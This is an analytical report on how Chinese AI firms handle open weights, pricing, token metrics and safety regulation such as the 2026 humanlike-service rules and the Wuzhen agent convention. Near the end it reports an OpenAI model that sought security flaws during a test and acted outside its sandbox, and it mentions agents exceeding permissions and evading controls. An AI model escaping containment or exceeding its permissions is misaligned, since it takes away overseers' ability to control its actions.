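Open weights bring in no money by themselves. In February 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, explained that the company earns its return when people train and run models on its cloud (Alibaba, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, 2026). But customers can run a published model on another company's cloud, which weakens this plan. Huawei Cloud, for example, sells access to Alibaba's Qwen.

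In spring 2026 Alibaba released three new models without publishing their weights. One was Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, sound, images and video. Its predecessor had been open. According to Digital Today, Alibaba Cloud said developers downloaded the Omni series relatively little. That doesn't explain why the coding model Qwen3.6-Plus was closed too. The Decoder gave a broader reason, that Alibaba wanted more revenue from business customers while its cloud unit faced intense competition from ByteDance.

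Then in August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model it had opened. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, attributes the change to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies winning customers with cheap open models. The free version handled only text and couldn't take the full million tokens of input that the paid version accepts. Its licence also required any business earning more than 50 million dollars a year from selling the model as a service to get separate permission, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026). That condition addresses the weakness in Tsai's plan, because it stops a large competitor from freely selling Alibaba's best model.

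Three months later, on 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched its best model, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. It sells the model only through its own apps and its API, the interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a model. Alibaba had kept this line of models closed since January 2025, except for Qwen3.8-Max, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the closed release as a break with earlier flagships. The company still promises to open smaller Qwen4 models, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

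It's unclear how much say Zhou had in this. LatePost described him in 2025 as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models, but he gave up the cloud CTO post in April 2026. His biography in *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale* (Zhou, 2026) lists him as chief scientist and senior vice president at Alibaba.

Shum's rule doesn't quite fit what happened, since Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. Zhou's argument about power fits less well, because it applies most strongly to the most advanced models, which Alibaba usually withholds. His argument about cheap experiments fits better, because few companies could run a Max model anyway. At one byte per parameter, the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8-Max take up 2,400 gigabytes. Just holding them would take 17 of Alibaba's M890 AI chips, which have 144 gigabytes of memory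 each.

Huawei sold its Pangu models as a cloud service in 2025. In March 2026 Zhou Yuefeng, Huawei Cloud's chief executive, said that Huawei insisted on developing Pangu itself and open-sourcing it. He said the full-scale model was already open and that multimodal versions would follow, GMT8 Press reported. In the same speech he promoted other companies' models on Huawei's token service. Open-sourcing Pangu probably costs Huawei little revenue, because few customers had chosen Huawei for Pangu, and it can earn money from chips, hosting and post-training whichever model they pick. Huawei's decision is therefore a poor guide to what a company with a leading model would do.

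### Yao Shunyu on consumers and businesses

Alibaba's habit of charging for its best model makes sense if business customers will pay extra for quality. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, had predicted this at the AGI-Next Summit on 10 January 2026, where he said that consumer and business models were diverging. Most ChatGPT users, he said, don't always need high intelligence, and many notice little improvement over the year before, but at work a more intelligent model usually makes people more productive. Yao therefore expected the gap between the leading models and slightly weaker ones to widen in the business market, where he thought larger-scale pre-training was especially important, as Yu reported.

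A small difference in reliability might barely be noticeable in a chat but can matter a great deal when an agent works through a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of such jobs, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes about 36%.

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the business market differently. Su told DW (2026) that many companies don't need the best model and want one that is good enough, reasonably priced, transparent and easy to get, which open weights provide. Both views can be right for different jobs, since sorting customer emails needs much less skill than repairing a large program. Yao himself said that companies could create substantial economic value just by using existing models in more places, and that the obstacle was often the working environment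 and people's education.

ByteDance's experience supports only part of Yao's argument. Tan Dai, president of Volcano Engine as of June 2026, said that people used to run video models more at weekends. The company's Seedance 2.0 now handles more than twice as much work on weekdays as at weekends, which suggests that people use it for their jobs. However, although the needs of consumers and businesses may be diverging, ByteDance doesn't seem to be building separate models for them. Cheng Zi reports in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race* that ByteDance folded its specialised coding model into the general Doubao-Seed-2.1, and that the same model runs a new task mode in the Doubao consumer app.

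### Li Feifei on paying for results

Alibaba Cloud has started to describe agents as a third kind of user. At its forum during the World AI Conference in July 2026, the host called them the "first user" of cloud computing. Yang Xinjun, who runs the company's database business, said customers had created about 40,000 databases with its PostgreSQL service in five years, while agents had created about 120,000 in the past few months.

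That is a striking change in who operates the cloud, but it is weaker evidence about demand, because an agent can set up a database for one experiment and abandon it minutes later, which a human engineer would rarely do. A person or company also still pays the bill.

Li Feifei, Alibaba Cloud's CTO, discussed that bill with Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports a widely used set of tools for building neural networks. Li said companies buy subscription software for its results and don't pay by the processor time or memory it uses. He expected the market to move soon to agents that solve particular problems, with customers paying for the final result. Collier agreed about the direction but said somebody has to pay for the data centres and the GPUs (the chips that run most large models). Customers, he said, will say they don't care how many GPUs a job needs.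 赵 quotes both men.

Li's comparison is slightly imprecise, because a company pays its software subscription whether or not the software is useful. A seller paid by results takes much more risk. Suppose a provider charges 10 yuan for each finished job and spends 3 yuan on computing for each attempt. If half the attempts succeed, a finished job takes two attempts on average and costs the provider 6 yuan. If only a quarter succeed, it takes four attempts and costs 12 yuan, so the provider loses 2 yuan per job. Under token pricing, the customer would pay for the failed attempts. Payment by results also requires both sides to agree on what counts as finished, which is easier for a parcel delivery than for a marketing plan.

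Collier thought providers could cover part of the cost with better software. He cited work on running DeepSeek's models that had cut the cost of a token by 60% in six months and nearly tripled the output of the same hardware. A provider paid by results could keep such savings.

Alibaba hasn't applied Li's idea to its main product. Four months after the forum, it priced Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. But it also advertised the average cost of a finished task, which is closer to what Li's customers would want to know. On the company's internal Work360 test, that cost fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

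### Tan Dai's tokens

Tan Dai's preferred measure is token usage, which in April 2026 he called "a core metric for measuring the pace of AI development", as Cheng Yu (2026) reported in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*. Daily use of the Doubao models had reached 120 trillion tokens, roughly 1,000 times the level at their launch in May 2024. By 23 June it was 180 trillion, a 1,500-fold rise in 25 months, which means use doubled about every ten weeks on average.

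Daily token use has grown more slowly in 2026. It doubled in the three months before the April announcement, from about 60 trillion to 120 trillion tokens a day, and then rose by half, or about another 60 trillion, in a little under three months. Cheng Zi dates the 50% rise from the end of 2025, but this conflicts with the April figures.

The total probably includes use by ByteDance's own apps, but this is unconfirmed. Cheng Zi describes the 180 trillion as use of Volcano Engine's MaaS products, which would mean use by outside customers. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* attributes it to the Doubao model and mentions both consumer and business use. Neither gives separate figures for consumer and business use. Tan also said that 200 business customers had each used more than a trillion tokens, but that is a running total, and 200 trillion tokens is little more than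 one day's use at the June rate.

Tan's interviewer had heard that Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target for the year was 15 billion yuan. Tan wouldn't discuss the number but confirmed that the company had raised its target. At 180 trillion tokens a day for a year, 15 billion yuan works out at about 0.23 yuan, or 3 US cents, per million tokens. Alibaba charges more than 40 times as much for input to Qwen4-Max. Cheaper models and discounts could explain some of the difference, but one would expect a low average if many of the tokens came from ByteDance's own apps and brought in no MaaS revenue.

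The research firm IDC put Volcano Engine's market share at 46.4% in 2024 and 49.2% in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Fire Volcano CEO Tan Dai* (2025). This is a share of the calls that customers make to large models on public clouds in China, not of revenue, and it leaves out companies that download an open model and run it themselves. Many do this with Qwen on Alibaba Cloud, as 环球网 reported in September 2025, so the count favours a company that sells its models mainly through an API. Alibaba has its own figure, a 40.1% share of what it calls full-stack AI cloud services.

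Even an exact count of tokens wouldn't measure their value. A model that writes more than necessary or needs several attempts uses more tokens than one that gets the answer straight away. Qwen3.8-Max had a low price per token but used so many tokens that it cost 1.13 dollars per task in one set of independent tests, against 0.86 dollars for its Chinese competitor Kimi K3, which scored higher. Alibaba then reported that Qwen4-Max used 24 to 35% fewer tokens per task on Work360. If customers gave it the same amount of work, Tan's core metric would fall even though the customers were better off.

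Tan seems to accept some of this. By mid-2026 he was saying that token revenue mattered most, and that revenue depends on customers finding the tokens worth paying for. He also argued that better models would do more for the business than lower prices. Volcano Engine helped start a price war in 2024, and Tan said prices fell then because models "were only worth that much at the time". He thinks they can cost more now that they do more valuable work. His rule is that a customer should gain at least two or three times what it costs to switch. If one second of an advertisement used to cost 100 yuan to film and Seedance can produce it for a few yuan, the customer has plenty of reason to switch, so the provider doesn't need to be the cheapest.

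The argument is about the most a customer would pay, but competition can keep the price well below that. Tan said that Seedance was number one in China, and it brought in more than half of Volcano Engine's MaaS growth. He said competition was more intense in language models. Tan's interviewer noted that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had raised its prices three times, but this was because demand had exceeded supply. In November, Alibaba instead charged a quarter less per input token for Qwen4-Max than for the weaker model it replaced.

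## What they have said about safety and regulation

Only the technical heads' own remarks are good evidence of what they think about safety. All five companies have duties under China's AI rules and signed a pledge on agents in November 2026, but a company has to obey a law even if its CTO thinks the law is foolish, and its policy staff can sign a pledge without asking the CTO. The technical heads' views on model quality and prices are easier to identify because they give their own opinions on those subjects, even if those opinions suit the company.

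### The rules on generative AI

China doesn't yet have a general AI law. It has a series of narrower rules, starting with a regulation on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The main rule for large models is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other government bodies, and it took effect on 15 August 2023.

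The 2023 measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. The Doubao app is therefore covered, but a bank that runs a Qwen model only for its own staff probably isn't. The exemption matters to cloud providers because many of their customers use models internally.

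Article 4 of the measures begins with a duty to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. Safety here includes political censorship as well as protection for users. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination, from choosing training data to running the service, and must not use their algorithms, data or platforms to compete unfairly. Other regulations require them to file certain algorithms with the authorities and label AI-generated content.

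The CAC enforces its rules. By July 2026, the first stage of a campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information across the whole industry, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), another law firm's newsletter.

### Why Doubao and Qwen closed their custom agents

A newer set of measures, in force since 15 July 2026, covers services such as AI companions that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve that kind of interaction.

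According to Latham & Watkins, a provider must not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and it needs a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other humanlike service. If a user of any age seems to be growing dependent, the provider must remind them that the content comes from an AI and, every two hours, tell them how long they have been using it. When it detects a risk of suicide, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise.

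Providers must assess the safety of a humanlike service before launch and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

ByteDance and Alibaba reacted by removing features from their apps, Doubao and Qwen. Both apps had let people create "agents", which here meant chatbots with a chosen name, personality and tone, such as a tutor, an assistant or a companion. On 3 July Doubao told its users that the feature would close on 15 July, and that they would be unable to see or recover the related data in the app after 15 October. The next day Qwen announced that it would close its humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that Qwen's users would also lose their old conversations.

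Doubao's notice attributed the closure to "product function adjustments". But 15 July was the day the measures took effect, and Qwen's notice used almost the same term for humanlike services as the measures do, so the connection between the closure and the measures is fairly clear.

The measures didn't require either company to go this far. They exempt most tutors and work assistants, and they allow companions for adults. The companies probably had trouble telling these kinds of agent apart. *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (张, 2026) says a service falls under the measures if it imitates a human being, continues over time and involves emotional interaction. An agent with a name and a fixed personality may meet the first condition as soon as someone creates it, and the second if a user keeps coming back. Whether it meets the third can depend on the conversation, since someone might create a maths tutor and,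 a month later, start telling it about a divorce. Closing the whole feature would be much simpler than checking large numbers of user-made agents one by one.

张 also questions whether regulators should apply rules based on the type of service, because general chatbots such as ChatGPT can lead to emotional dependence too. Even after the closures, for example, a person who confided in a custom companion can still confide in the ordinary Doubao or Qwen chatbot.

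Fines are unlikely to have worried either company much. The largest fine in the measures is 200,000 yuan, or about 30,000 dollars, for violations that harm people's life or health. Volcano Engine's model service would sell that much in about seven minutes if it met its reported revenue target. But other laws carry their own penalties, and regulators can order a provider to stop the service.

*恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the closures as voluntary and as a sign that the industry now agrees on the need for compliance. The closures are at least as consistent with caution, because a company that can't tell exactly what the law prohibits has a reason to avoid anything that might be illegal, whatever its managers think of the law.

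### Framework 3.0

AI agents are the main new subject of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. China's national cybersecurity standards committee released the framework on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework isn't binding. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Wen said the first version covered risks within AI systems and in their use, and the second added wider effects, such as those on jobs. The third focuses more on agents and robots, because their actions directly affect the real world.

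*人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会, 2026) includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents and lists preventing loss of control among its principles. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. These concerns are much broader than the 2023 measures' concern with illegal content. A technical head who wanted to talk publicly about loss of control could cite the framework as an official document.

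The framework recommends that companies build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said it combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said regular specialist tests were still lacking for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). That gap matters to a provider such as Huawei Cloud, which hosts many models that other companies trained.

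Some of this guidance may become compulsory. In July 2026 China's standards administration approved work on a mandatory national standard for the safety of agent applications, and the government's economic planning agency promised to speed up the AI law, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly news digest from a national engineering centre.

The cloud providers have some influence over such documents. Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), general guidance on the safe use of AI that the same standards committee published for comment in January 2026. The draft names 51 main authors, none of whom is a technical head of the five providers.

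### The Wuzhen convention

Twenty organisations issued a self-discipline convention on AI agents on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference, a yearly event in Wuzhen, eastern China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, drafted it with the companies. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu signed, and ByteDance took part through Douyin, its Chinese video business, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). The other signatories include the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, the payments company Ant, and the security firms Qi'anxin and 360.

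The signatories agreed to eight measures:

1. build systems of trust for agents;
2. build infrastructure that connects agents;
3. make agents from different companies work together more easily;
4. strengthen their security;
5. improve how companies govern them;
6. protect users' rights;
7. bring agents into more industries;
8. share the technology widely.

About half of these concern safety, and the rest would help the companies sell agents. The two aims overlap, because a business is more likely to let its agent deal with a supplier's agent if it can check who controls the supplier's agent.

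The security measure covers risk assessment in advance, monitoring while agents run, and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong. The companies also promise to "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, and to share information about risks. 崔 (2026) reported in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* that the stated dangers are agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or behave in ways nobody can control.

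These are sensible promises, but outsiders would find it hard to show that a company had broken one. The signatories say they will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but neither 快科技 nor ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) mentions a penalty, a deadline or an inspection. According to an item from the business-data firm Tianyancha, republished by DoNews, the convention has no binding force.

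快科技 describes the convention as a way to carry out a government policy on agents that calls for stronger self-discipline in the industry, so the companies didn't act entirely on their own initiative. A company that sells to state customers and needs regulators' goodwill would have good reasons to sign, even if its engineers had no strong views on the matter.

Tencent and Baidu were among the first 31 signatories of a separate pledge in July 2026 on personal data in agents, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). Chinese AI companies made broader safety commitments in December 2024, but it is unconfirmed which of the five signed them.

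### Who speaks about safety

It is also unconfirmed how much the technical heads have said about safety or regulation in person. Zhou Jingren's warning in January 2026 about a few giants controlling the best AI is related, but it concerned economic power, not false output, data security, misuse or loss of human control.

At Alibaba, other people speak on these subjects as part of their jobs. Fu Hongyu directs the AI governance centre at the company's research institute and leads a research group for its technology ethics committee. In July 2026 he told reporters at an Asia-Pacific economic meeting in Chengdu that China practises "agile governance". He meant that regulators set clear limits and supervise the services people use as well as the models behind them, while standards bodies quickly turn the industry's best practices into standards so that the rules keep up with the technology. 蔡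 (2026), in *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇*, reports the interview.

The July measures support the first part of this description, since they regulate companionship as a service but not most other uses of the same model. The safety framework has had three versions in three years, which also suggests that the guidance can change quickly. The claim about clear limits is weaker, because three weeks before Fu spoke, his company announced that it would close many kinds of agents, including some that the measures exempt.

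Fu also discussed an OpenAI model that looked for security flaws on its own during a test and acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. He said this exposed an imbalance between attack and defence, and that the response should focus on stronger cyber defence and use AI to help protect important infrastructure. He thought Chinese open-source models showed promise for this.

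The case involves both loss of control and a capability that criminals could misuse. Better defences would limit the damage from either, even if the dangerous model belonged to someone else. But they wouldn't help explain why the model left its sandbox or stop the next one from trying. Fu's praise for open models also serves Alibaba's interests, and attackers can download the same models that defenders use.

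Wen Jia, Alibaba's president of public affairs, talked about data security and responsibility at Wuzhen. She asked why anyone should give an agent their bank account and password. She compared agents to mobile payments, saying the public trusted those more because the government could regulate them than because of Alipay, the payment service Alibaba started. 徐 (2026) quotes her in *从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案*. This is a commercial argument for regulation, because it implies that people will hand more of their affairs to agents if they believe somebody is supervising the companies.

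Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice president and the company's editor-in-chief, spoke for Tencent on the subject. He told 崔 that data now moves between models, tools and systems, so companies need to verify identities, keep records that others can audit and settle who is responsible. He said Tencent gives each agent limited permissions, logs what it does, blocks high-risk operations automatically and lets people stop it at any time. The human control he described is over an agent's access to company systems. In the published remarks, he didn't address the harder question of whether a very capable model might evade such controls.

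Who speaks about safety and regulation probably depends on how companies divide the work. Large companies have policy departments, which usually handle questions about the law from regulators and reporters. Alibaba Cloud divided the subjects similarly at its forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Li Feifei, the CTO, discussed infrastructure and pricing, while Zhu Jianyue, who runs the cloud unit's security products, warned that an agent without proper security would become a time bomb. Zhu also announced a security centre for agents with 150 vulnerability checks, as 赵 reported.

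The commercial setting explains less than one might expect, because company events evidently leave room to discuss dangers that a product or a standard can address. Zhu Jianyue's warning was part of a product launch. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the same conference Tony Li, the founder of Keenon Robotics, called for a safety assessment framework for humanoid robots. Company events probably discourage speakers from dwelling on dangers for which the company has nothing to sell.

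Political caution may also be a factor, although this is inference. The July measures let the authorities call in a provider's legal representative or principal officer if a humanlike service poses serious safety risks or causes an incident. An executive whose company depends on the same officials for approvals has little to gain from criticising the rules in public. Praise carries less risk, which is a reason to treat Wen's and Fu's favourable remarks as somewhat weaker evidence of their private views.
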